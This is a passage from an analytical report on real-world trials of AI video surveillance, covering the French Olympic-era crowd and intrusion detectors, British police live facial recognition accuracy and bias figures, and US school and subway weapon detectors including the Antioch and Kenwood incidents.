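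Results for fires and fallen people were even worse, and only the police and Cannes tried to detect them. The fire detectors reacted to car lights, emergency lights, illuminated signs and the reflections of fountains at sunrise and sunset. Four of the seven fire alerts counted by the police were correct, which is a better result but based on too few alerts to conclude much. During setup, the Paris police found that the software confused a person on the ground with any object of about the same size, and they decided not to use fall detection in operation. In Cannes, the software reported the sidewalk as a fallen person.

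Wintics did not offer weapon detection because it considered its software too weak, so only Cannes tested it, using software from Videtics. At the film festival, people triggered false alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose. The software also missed some guns carried by police officers, especially those held close to the body. It had improved by the Christmas market, where it detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. Police also responded to an alert at the funfair and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall. This was the only time during the four Cannes events that officers went to check something because of an alert.

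### 37,194 alarms at the film festival

The Cannes festival is the trial's clearest example of an overloaded control room. In 13 days, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or about one every 30 seconds, day and night. A single municipal police officer was on duty to handle them, working from a separate room and keeping the log by hand. Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms. None required anyone to intervene in person, and everyone the software detected in a restricted zone was a security guard from the festival building.

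That is about 168 alarms per camera per day, compared with about one per camera every three days at the RATP during the Olympics. Cannes and the RATP used different software, but settings and camera positions probably explain much of the difference. Cannes had only four days in May to set up its cameras, because an official representing the ministry had to be present.

For the later events, the city chose cameras mounted lower, spent longer preparing and raised the alert thresholds. Videtics provided on-call support, and the city improved the workstation so that an officer could do other work at the same time. Officers who had called the first system discouraging were now satisfied, saying that the alerts still contained many errors but made more sense. This is good evidence that tuning made the workload bearable, but weaker evidence that detection improved, since higher thresholds also mean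 more missed events.

Some problems were setup mistakes. At the Nice-Cannes marathon, someone had configured the wrong-way detector backward, and Videtics could not correct it before the race ended.

### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

The suppliers had trained their models before the trial on short video clips, and the laboratory had compared the models on footage made for the tests. Neither set of images could cover all the cameras, weather and furniture in the places where the software would be used. The Comité d'évaluation describes several causes of the difference in performance.

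Camera position was one of the most important factors in how well the software performed. The size of a person in the picture affects detection, and the same algorithm gave quite different results at different heights and distances. The RATP's cameras hang about 2.5 meters above the floor, mostly in enclosed spaces, where the software did better than outdoors. Cities often mount cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, which makes people appear smaller and harder to detect. But a camera can also be too close, because whole bodies must be visible for the software to count a crowd.

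Camera images also lack depth. A passenger standing on a platform can appear to have his head and chest over the tracks, so the software reports an intrusion. Passengers getting on and off trains caused the same error at the SNCF until it adjusted the zones.

Conditions changed after setup. Users had tuned their cameras in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off. At the Gare du Nord, the SNCF had added furniture for the Games, which the software reported as abandoned luggage. Detection at night was much worse. Some temporary cameras sent their footage over 4G, which did not always carry enough frames per second for the algorithm to work properly. A knock or a maintenance visit could also shift a camera, leaving its detection zone in the wrong place.

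None of this is surprising, and a longer trial could have corrected much of it. But the law permitted the software only for particular events, many of which lasted a few days, and did not allow anyone to collect footage from the cameras to train it further. Suppliers improved their models after the first tests, but had time to install only some of the improvements for the Olympics.

Errors were harder to understand because each alert on the operators' screens showed the camera and the type of event but didn't mark the part of the picture that had triggered it. The RATP would have liked such a marker, but the SNCF preferred not to have one, so that its operators would analyze the picture without being influenced by the software.

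### High thresholds and uncounted misses

Users received very few crowd-movement alerts. The RATP received one at a Taylor Swift concert before the Olympics and none during the Games, because it had set the required speed so high. The SNCF received two in the whole trial, the Paris police received two during the Paralympics, and Cannes received none at the festival. Users had chosen these thresholds to avoid false alerts. Lower thresholds might not have worked either, since the software could misclassify a group of people walking calmly in the same direction as a crowd movement.

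Crowd density detection had a similar problem. A typical setting triggered an alert only when a zone held more than ten people, at more than five per square meter. No one received a density alert at the Cannes festival, and the SNCF's 100% precision for density during the Olympics is based on five alerts.

Such figures can't show whether the software works. The Paris police nonetheless described its performance on crowd movement as satisfactory. The committee's report lists crowd movement among the events with satisfactory results in one passage but calls the crowd movement results uncertain in the next.

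The missing information is recall, which users could have measured by watching the same footage themselves or by staging events. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of footage, but only some users did them, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave bags, simulate fires and walk into restricted zones, as TfL had done in London. Users said they lacked the time and staff, which the committee accepted for crowd movements but less readily for simple events. The RATP wanted to run its own crowd simulations, but under the centralized contract it had no direct access to Wintics.

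Checking for missed detections sometimes took little effort. During the Paralympics, committee members at Vaires-sur-Marne saw that the software had detected two police patrols entering the restricted zone, and asked whether any others had gone in that day. The police had not checked until then, and found that there had been only two. Two detections out of two is a tiny sample, but it is one of the few measurements of recall in the report.

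The SNCF compared its alerts with the incident reports sent to its command post and found no missed event on the cameras and dates in question. This check can only reveal missed events that somebody noticed and reported, and it leaves out anything the cameras couldn't see. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on July 30, 2024, the SNCF looked into why it had received no density alert and found that none of the cameras set to detect crowding had a suitable view. The algorithm had therefore not made an error, and the incident does not count as a false negative, but a station manager relying on the system to report dangerous crowding would have received no warning.

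### Where the software helped

Intrusion detection is the best evidence for the software. At the Gare du Nord, an alert led a video operator to a person on the Eurostar tracks who had gone under the front of a train. Station security staff received a warning, and police later caught the person. The SNCF argues that an accident there could have disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours. Another alert showed someone in a closed tunnel, and a rail security team went in and issued a citation. Six of the SNCF's seven interventions during the trial were for intrusions.

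The RATP discovered dangerous behavior on its tracks that it hadn't fully known about, and changed its security arrangements in response. It also reported that its staff took half as long as before to intervene after an alert.

The software was most useful to the Paris police at Vaires-sur-Marne, where they used it to watch a large closed area across the river from the competitions. They didn't have enough officers to patrol it permanently. When an alert came in, a drone could check it and officers on bicycles could get there quickly.

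Elsewhere in Paris, exceptional numbers of police, soldiers, security guards and volunteers were present during the Games. The committee found one camera watching a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. It concluded that the software had been less useful at the Olympics than at ordinary events, although Parliament had used the Olympics to justify the trial.

The SNCF had considered this when choosing its stations. The software was most useful where there were too few staff to watch the whole site but enough to respond. So the SNCF didn't use it near the Stade de France, where there were plenty of staff, or in stations where nobody could arrive in time to deal with an intruder.

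Heavy policing is a good but probably incomplete explanation for the low number of interventions in Paris. The katana was the only result when Cannes kept using the software after the summer, at smaller events and with better settings.

Most users wanted to keep using the software. Five of the SNCF's six video operators said so in an internal survey, and one of them told the committee that the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what caused them. RATP staff were enthusiastic, but police officers were more divided, and one said the software might be the future but was not the present. Users' support matters because staff who distrust a monitor stop looking at its alerts. But it doesn't measure accuracy, since operators see the false alerts and rarely learn about the misses.

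Many users also wanted the software to do more. RATP staff suggested detecting fights and following individuals without biometrics, and one wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators asked for automatic searches for people, and officials in Cannes asked for license-plate tracking. The Paris police wanted to use the software at short notice to respond to incidents. When fiber-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights in a row during the Olympics, the police considered setting up an intrusion alert, but the case did not strictly fit the law and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers watched the camera footage themselves and found that a stone marten had damaged the cables.

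### From a trial to 2030

The committee declined to recommend whether to end, extend or make permanent the use of the software, because it considered that a political choice. It also warned that a trial limited to special events and so few products could not show whether AI is worth using in video surveillance generally. In September 2024, four months before the report came out, Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of Parliament that he strongly favored renewal.

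Parliament first tried to pass an extension by adding it to a bill on transport security. On April 24, 2025, the Constitutional Council struck it down because it was not even indirectly connected to the original bill. The objection was procedural, so the government could try again. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, cited the ruling in a submission to the Council on another law.

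It did so in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. When a committee of the Assemblée nationale discussed the bill, one deputy argued that the 2024 Games had left too little time to prepare algorithmic video surveillance. This fits the evaluation, in which nearly every user complained about short setup periods. The extension continued the trial until 2027.

The next law, generally known as RIPOST, went further. Its full title refers to immediate responses to threats to public order, security and tranquility. The Sénat (2026) debated the relevant article on May 20, 2026, under a heading that referred to a longer trial and a wider scope. Parliament adopted the law in July, when Nuñez was interior minister. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that on August 14 the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions.

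According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which summarizes the law after the Council's decision (2026-915 DC), article 50 extends the trial to 2030. It also loosens the link to special events. Authorities can now use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. An authorization can last three months instead of one, and authorities can renew it while the threat continues.

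Letting a system stay in one place for months answers one of the users' main complaints, since it can be tuned much better than one installed for a concert. It would also make it easier to measure false alerts on ordinary days and to stage regular tests. But La Quadrature du Net points out that it allows near-permanent surveillance, and that authorities had already found a sufficient security risk at Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards. A ministerial order will list the eligible places, which were still unknown in September 2026. It was also unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

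## Live facial recognition by British police

British police use live facial recognition to identify people, which French law barred the Olympic software from doing. A police camera films people walking past, and software checks each face against a watchlist. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British forces scanned 8.6 million faces in one year, up from 4.7 million the year before.

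Facial recognition is easier to test than software that detects crowd movement or abnormal behavior. An alert is either right or wrong about who someone is, and a tester can send known people past the camera and count how many the software misses. Britain therefore has a proper measurement of recall in real crowds, which the Willesden Green and Paris trials lacked.

### How a passing face triggers an alert

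The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, and the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, use NEC's NeoFace software. Officers first compile a watchlist. The British Transport Police include on theirs people wanted by the police or the courts and people under court orders with conditions.

The software finds the faces in the video and drops any that are too small or turned too far from the camera. It scores each remaining face for similarity to every photo on the list and sends an alert if the highest score passes the threshold. An officer then compares the picture with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

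Every photo on the list is another chance of a false match. If a passer-by who isn't on the list has a probability q of matching each photo, the chance of at least one false match among N photos is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is close to Nq when Nq is small. Doubling the list therefore roughly doubles the false alerts. Recall barely changes, because a wanted person only has to match their own photo. Adding people to the list produces more correct alerts only if those people walk past the camera.

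No British law sets the threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, the College of Policing issued guidance after the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The College tells forces to maximize true alerts while keeping the false alert rate "acceptable," which leaves each force to decide what is acceptable.

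### Early results in Cardiff and London

South Wales Police began their trial at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The system flagged 2,470 potential matches, of which 2,297 were false, according to The Verge Today's *Facial recognition program used by British police yielded thousands of false positives*, which relies on reporting by *The Guardian*. Precision was therefore 7%. The article reports a database of 500,000 images, which gives each passer-by 50 times as many chances of a false match as a list of 10,000 would. These figures don't give a false-positive rate or recall.

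*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a recall of about 72% and a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000 in the London trials of 2016 to 2019. These are averages over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 photos. On a street with 30,000 passers-by a day, officers would have had to deal with about 30 false alerts a day.

### Volunteers in real crowds

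Mansfield's own study tested a newer version of NeoFace. The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the study from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, NPL sent 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 past police cameras during five real operations. Three were on Oxford Street, one was at Piccadilly Circus and one was in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers were extras from acting agencies, and the youngest were police cadets. An estimated 132,000 members of the public passed the same cameras.

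Each volunteer posed for a photo like those police take in custody, then walked through the camera's view several times. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each pass, so NPL knew who had passed and when, for about 4,000 passes in total.

The volunteers weren't on the police watchlists, because alerts about them would have interrupted the operations, so NPL replayed the recorded video later. To measure recall, it added the volunteers' photos to a list of about 178,000 custody images. It then removed those photos to measure false alerts, since any match with a volunteer had to be wrong. The long list produced enough false alerts to estimate a rate, which NPL scaled down to more realistic list sizes using the rule that false alerts grow in proportion to list size.

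| Threshold | Recall | False alerts per pass, 178,000 photos | Estimated false alerts, 10,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 1 in 25,000 |

In NPL's headline result, recall was 89% at the default threshold of 0.60, with settings that accept more faces at awkward angles. At these settings, about one passer-by in 6,000 triggered a false alert with a list of 10,000 photos, or one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000.

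There were no false alerts in 4,000 passes at 0.64, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000 by the usual 95% limit, or 1 in 24,000 after scaling. The real uncertainty is larger, because the passes came from only 405 people and a few faces cause many of the errors. Both false alerts at 0.62, for example, involved the same volunteer.

The study also shows that a test on still photographs can understate how often the software misses people on the street. When NPL searched the list using about 4,000 still photos of the volunteers, the software put the right person first every time. Only 13 of those correct matches scored below 0.653, so a threshold of 0.64 would have rejected fewer than 0.4% of them. On the street, the same software missed 21% of the same group at that threshold, partly because of crowding. On the busiest day, at the 0.60 threshold, recall was 91% for volunteers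 taller than 170 cm but 77% for shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Unlike NIST's video test, the street test used the police's own cameras on streets where they operate.

Real operations are probably harder than the test. NPL took the volunteers' photos within a day or two of filming them, while a custody photo may be years old. It asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they walked toward the camera, and all five days were bright and sunny. Extreme heat in Cardiff broke the original cameras, and recall with the replacement was much lower until NPL adjusted the face detection settings and ran the video again. The 89% therefore partly reflects tuning on the test footage.

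No officers reviewed the matches, so the study doesn't measure how many errors human review would catch. It also can't predict precision, which depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 footage to evaluate Corsight's Apollo 4, another live system. This makes the two products easier to compare, but the results still reflect the cameras, crowds and weather of five summer days.

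### Errors by ethnicity, sex and age

At 0.56, the lowest threshold Mansfield tested, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, 8 were Asian and 3 were White. Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes, while White volunteers made 45%. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, the software falsely matched 3 Black, 4 Asian and no White volunteers, which is too few to establish a difference between groups. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher, partly for this reason.

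A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but it doesn't remove whatever makes the software confuse Black faces more often. If police scan enough people or use a long enough watchlist, there can be enough false alerts for the difference to show again.

Recall also differed between groups. At a threshold of 0.60, it was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else, which narrowly missed the conventional limit for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). Under the study's standard, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not significant. This standard is weak because the same system would be more likely to pass in a smaller study, where fewer differences would be significant. Recall was also significantly lower for volunteers under 21, at 84%, than for older ones, but most of the younger volunteers were cadets who came on the most crowded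 day.

These errors affect different people. Lower recall means the police find fewer of the listed people in a group, while more false alerts mean officers question more people who aren't on the list.

In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the study's independent testing and the improvement in accuracy. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, argued that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could use settings to mitigate. Mansfield did find a significant race bias at low thresholds, but no significant difference by sex.

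### The Met's figures for 2025 and 2026

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (October 2025) reports 962 arrests made using the technology between September 2024 and September 2025. Over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The software scanned more than three million faces and raised 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people it wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

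Eight of the 10 were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40%, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The result stops being significant only if the share was about half or more. The imbalance is also in the same direction as NPL's results at lower thresholds, so it deserves more weight than ten cases would on their own.

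The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every operation separately. Adding up the 178 operations from January to June gives about 3.0 million faces, 1,674 alerts, 10 false alerts and 825 arrests. Precision was therefore 99.4%, or about 98% if the roughly 30 alerts the Met classed as true but unconfirmed were all wrong.

Most of the Met's alerts were correct, whereas most were false in the worked example that applied NEC's still-photo scores to an airport-sized crowd. The Met's false-positive rate, about 1 in 300,000, is some 300 times lower than the rate in that example. People on the watchlist were also more common in the Met's crowds than in the example, with a correct alert for about one face in 1,800.

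About half of the alerts led to an arrest and another eighth to some other recorded outcome, so roughly 60% gave officers a reason to act, far more than the share of relevant alerts in Paris. Many of the remaining alerts were presumably for people who were on the watchlist because of court conditions and weren't breaking them.

The record doesn't measure recall. If recall matched the 79% that NPL found at the 0.64 threshold, the Met's cameras missed listed people more than 400 times in those six months, and old custody photos would probably make that number higher. The arrest count also doesn't show how many of the people arrested would have been found without the cameras.

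The Met's watchlists are also growing: all had fewer than 10,000 photos when NPL did its study, but the force used about 16,800 at the start of 2026 and 18,500 by early September. With the same threshold and the same kind of crowd, the false-positive rate should grow roughly in proportion to watchlist size.

The Met has also tried cameras attached to street furniture in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby. The Met reported one false alert among almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the Met had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not verify the figure.

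### One alert at London's railway stations, and it was wrong

The British Transport Police began their trial at London Bridge station on February 11, 2026. They mounted cameras in station concourses, because there was no room for the vans that other forces use, and set the threshold at 0.64. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) said the results would be laughable if not for their implications for people's rights.

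Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that by the end of July the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces over 18 deployments and spent £320,786 on equipment hire and staff, with one false alert and still no arrests.

The police can say that the software made one mistake in 330,000 faces, and critics can say of the same result that every alert was wrong. Both statements are true, because the first measures errors as a share of faces scanned and the second as a share of alerts.

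| | Met, January–June 2026 | British Transport Police, February–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.0 million | over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 1,674 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face scanned | about 1 in 300,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 99.4% | 0% |
| Arrests resulting from alerts | 825 | 0 |

A commuter who isn't on the list can use the rate of false alerts per face to estimate how likely the software is to flag her by mistake. The risk is small for one trip but greater for someone who passes the cameras every day. An officer can use the share of correct alerts to judge how much to trust an alert. Neither figure measures recall, which the police would need to judge whether the software can find people in a station.

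Police wording can confuse the error rate per face scanned with the error rate per alert. According to a British Transport Police information sheet, about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect in the Met's experience. That figure must be per face scanned. The Met's 2026 record gives about 1 error in 167 alerts.

The critics' 0% is correct but is weak evidence about the software, because it comes from a single alert. Even if 90% of the software's alerts were correct, the first alert would be false in one trial out of ten. The police's figure doesn't show that the software can detect anyone, just as the low alert count at Willesden Green doesn't show that the weapon detector can detect weapons.

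At the Met's rates, scanning 500,000 faces would produce one or two false alerts and about 280 correct ones. The transport trial had about the expected number of false alerts but, surprisingly, no correct ones.

*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes the transport police as saying they had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. This can't be the main reason, because the Met uses the same software at the same threshold and gets several alerts at most of its operations. The watchlist is a better explanation. The transport police included only people of interest to their own force, used only their own custody photos, and limited the trial to serious offenses. There may have been very few such people, and they may not have passed through those stations on the 18 occasions.

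Four arrests made without a face match support this. Officers at the deployments identified the four people as wanted by other forces. The trial's rules kept people wanted only by other forces off the watchlist, so the software could not have found them however well it worked.

The software may also have missed listed people. If its recall in stations were 79%, it would have less than a 1% chance of missing three listed people in a row. But NPL tested the software on streets, with different cameras, and a badly placed camera could miss nearly everyone. The police could check this by adding a few dozen volunteers to the list and having them walk across the concourse.

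### The case for continuing and the case against

The strongest argument for the police is the Met's record. On London's streets, the software finds listed people with few false alerts, and officers review each alert before they approach anyone. In Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, Lindsey Chiswick, a Met director, adds that people who aren't listed can pass without being stopped, and that the software immediately deletes their facial data.

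The transport police also argue that their deployments helped in other ways. During the deployments, crime fell and officers made 13 arrests, none directly from a face match. The force attributes the fall to the wider operation and the larger number of officers, so it isn't evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, accepts that the technology works but thinks police must show that each use is proportionate. In Carter's article, he argues that a shop can call the technology a success if known shoplifters stay away, but police who use it at stations to catch people must catch some for it to succeed.

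Critics object to the scanning itself as well as the errors. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that it turns the public into "walking ID cards." In her view, a lower error rate would not solve the problem, because the software would still check millions of people who are not suspected of anything. Big Brother Watch (2025) also disputes the Met's claim that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. Errors are rare but can matter a lot to the people affected. Shaun Thompson says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

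Jaffer reports a poll, commissioned by a facial verification company, in which 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, but two-thirds worried that errors could lead to arrests of innocent people.

The critics of the transport trial have the better case so far. The police showed that false alerts were rare, which the Met's record had already made likely, but got no evidence that the cameras help them catch anyone on the railway. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that they nevertheless extended the trial until November and began using the cameras at Underground stations, starting with Victoria on August 11. The software will scan more faces at more stations, but if the watchlist stays as narrow, there may still be almost nobody for it to find.

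## Gun detection in American schools and transit systems

American schools use weapon detection far more widely than London or Paris ever did. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its Gun Detect software (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In January 2025 the software failed to detect a pistol before a fatal shooting in Nashville. Nine months later, in Baltimore County, it flagged a student holding a bag of chips, and police detained him at gunpoint after school officials had canceled the alert.

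### Cameras and walk-through scanners

Gun Detect analyzes footage from a school's existing security cameras, detects people and the objects around them, and flags objects that resemble firearms. It doesn't identify anyone. The gun has to be visible and large enough in the picture, and its size there depends on its distance from the camera and the camera's angle of view. At 10 meters, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 20 meters. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a 20-centimeter handgun seen from the side spans about 19 pixels, or about 10 at twice the distance. It would look even smaller from the front.

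Walk-through scanners can detect concealed guns. Those made by Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, use electromagnetic fields to sense metal objects and software to try to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. Staff search anyone who sets off an alert. The scanners can find a pistol in a backpack only if someone carries it through an entrance that has one. Cameras can monitor other areas, such as a cafeteria, all day, but they can't detect the pistol until someone takes it out, which may be seconds before the first shot.

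### Thousands of alerts, few for the police

Visible guns are so rare in schools that even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a district with 7,000 cameras has two real guns on camera in a year. For half of the alerts to be real, the district could have only two false alerts that year, so each camera would have to average 3,500 years between them.

A supplier can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but the system may then miss a real gun, and people could die. Omnilert told reporters that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" and that it therefore sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026). This policy is sensible if a false alert takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but it is much harder to defend if the alert can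 reach armed police, because a false alert could then also get someone killed.

Few of the gun-detection alerts in Baltimore County's schools have required a police response. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the company's software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of the software's flags therefore led to a police notification. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff received thousands of alerts. If that means at least 2,000, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 70 a day.

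A lawsuit over the Baltimore County incident overstates the inspector general's finding by claiming that more than 99% of alerts were false. As Matthews points out, some alerts were for replica weapons or for objects that deserved a closer look. A principal may want to know about a realistic toy gun even if the police don't need to come. The share of useful alerts is therefore probably above 1%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

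### The missed pistol at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, in the school cafeteria. He wounded another student and then killed himself. The district had adopted Omnilert's software in 2023 for $1 million, according to Nashville Scene, but the software raised no alert about his pistol.

The district and Omnilert explained the miss differently. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported the next day that, according to a district spokesman, the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, according to ABC 17 News. If distance was the problem, the district could have found out beforehand by having someone carry a replica through the cafeteria outside school hours, similar to the test Transport for London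 ran with a police officer at Willesden Green. Better detection software wouldn't have helped if the gun was hidden from every camera.

The software did raise an alert when police and school resource officers (police assigned to schools) arrived with their weapons, according to a local news report quoted in Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting*. So it was working that day and could detect some guns. The software in Cannes similarly detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. But officers responding to a shooting carry their guns openly, and the alert came too late to warn anyone.

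There may also have been too little time. Schachter, a school safety campaigner, writes that the camera had four seconds. At the Baltimore County school, district staff took about two minutes to review an alert. With a similar review, even a correct detection at Antioch would probably have reached the police after the first shots. Officers might still have learned from it where to go, but that is a smaller benefit than stopping an attack before it starts.

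In May 2026, a student wounded in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. He alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit the system. No court has ruled on those allegations. WPLN News reports that one of the cameras running the software was in the cafeteria, so the case may establish more precisely what was in that camera's view.

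### Evolv's scanners in schools and the New York subway

Within a week of the shooting, the district announced that Antioch would try Evolv's walk-through scanners, which, unlike the cameras, don't need the gun to be in view. But two months earlier, in November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had accused Evolv of making false claims about the scanners.

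The FTC alleged that Evolv had overstated its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The complaint describes a school where a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. The school then increased the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and lets some school customers cancel their contracts. It did not admit wrongdoing and said the case was about past marketing, not whether its technology worked.

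The settlement shows why a buyer should ask for the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the same sensitivity setting. Otherwise, a supplier could quote the miss rate from a sensitive setting and the false-positive rate from a less sensitive one, a combination no school could get. The settlement doesn't establish how accurate the scanners are.

New York City tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns. They did not say how many of the knives were illegal.

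The false-positive rate was therefore about 4.3% of scans. If the 12 knives account for all the correct alerts, precision was 9% overall and zero for guns. An average of 92 scans a day produced about four false alerts, which officers could easily handle. At a station entrance with 10,000 passengers a day, the same rate would mean about 430 daily searches of people without weapons.

The pilot found no guns in 2,749 scans, but this can't show whether the scanners would catch one. If one passenger in 2,000 carried a gun, even scanners that detected every gun could easily have found none. Someone with a gun could also see the scanner and leave. Evolv's chief executive had told investors that subways were not a good use for the product.

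### How a canceled alert brought police to Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and some of the steps come from The Baltimore Banner's reporting.

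| Time | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | Gun Detect software | Flagged an object in Allen's hand |
| Within seconds | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Judged that it looked like a gun and forwarded the image |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's system | Sent the alert to 15 people: 5 from the school system and 10 from the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative | Reviewed the alert and canceled it |
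| 7:17 | Kenwood's principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer |
| After 7:17 | School resource officer | Called the local police precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | First police officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty chip bag in his pocket. The Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing the students, says on its *Omnilert* page that officers also handcuffed and searched three of his friends.

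The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers, rather than simply mistaking a blue chip bag for a gun. Omnilert's spokesman also blamed the lighting and the color of the bag, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips.

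The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. As with the shoplifting detectors described earlier, the score may not be a real probability. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required notifying the police, so if 90% was a typical score for those alerts, it would be far too high as a probability.

The principal missed the cancellation because of how she viewed the alert. It arrived as a text message with a link to a video, which she opened, paused and enlarged. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text canceling the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

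Under district policy, the central safety staff made the decision, and principals received alerts only for their information. But the alert showed the principal a picture of what might be an armed student, and nothing in the system prevented her from passing it on. The resource officer and the precinct didn't stop the response either, although ten people in the police department had received the original alert. Omnilert says everyone who received it was notified of the cancellation. If so, some people in the police department had been told there was no threat 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

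### Whether the human review works

Schools and suppliers often reassure parents that a human checks every alert. At Kenwood, people checked a false alert three times, and armed police still came. Omnilert's staff wrongly passed the image on, the district's staff correctly canceled the alert, and the principal then looked at it herself.

The promise describes a procedure, but not how often reviewers are right or what happens after they decide. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of flags, which is weak evidence of their accuracy. Reviewers who rejected 96% of the images at random would produce the same figure, and would also reject 96% of the real guns. To judge the reviewers, the district would need to know how many real guns they reject and how many harmless objects they forward.

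The district could test the reviewers by inserting known images of guns, toys, phones and chip bags among the ordinary flags, without telling them which were which. This is a seeded test, in which testers stage or insert known events to see whether the monitor catches them. In a separate drill, the district could send a practice alert, cancel it, and check whether every recipient knew within a minute that it had been cancelled. The police precinct would have to take part, since a cancellation doesn't protect anyone if the dispatcher can't see it.

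Training records were poor too. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but were given no attendance logs to verify it. They found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alerts and provided no individual training.

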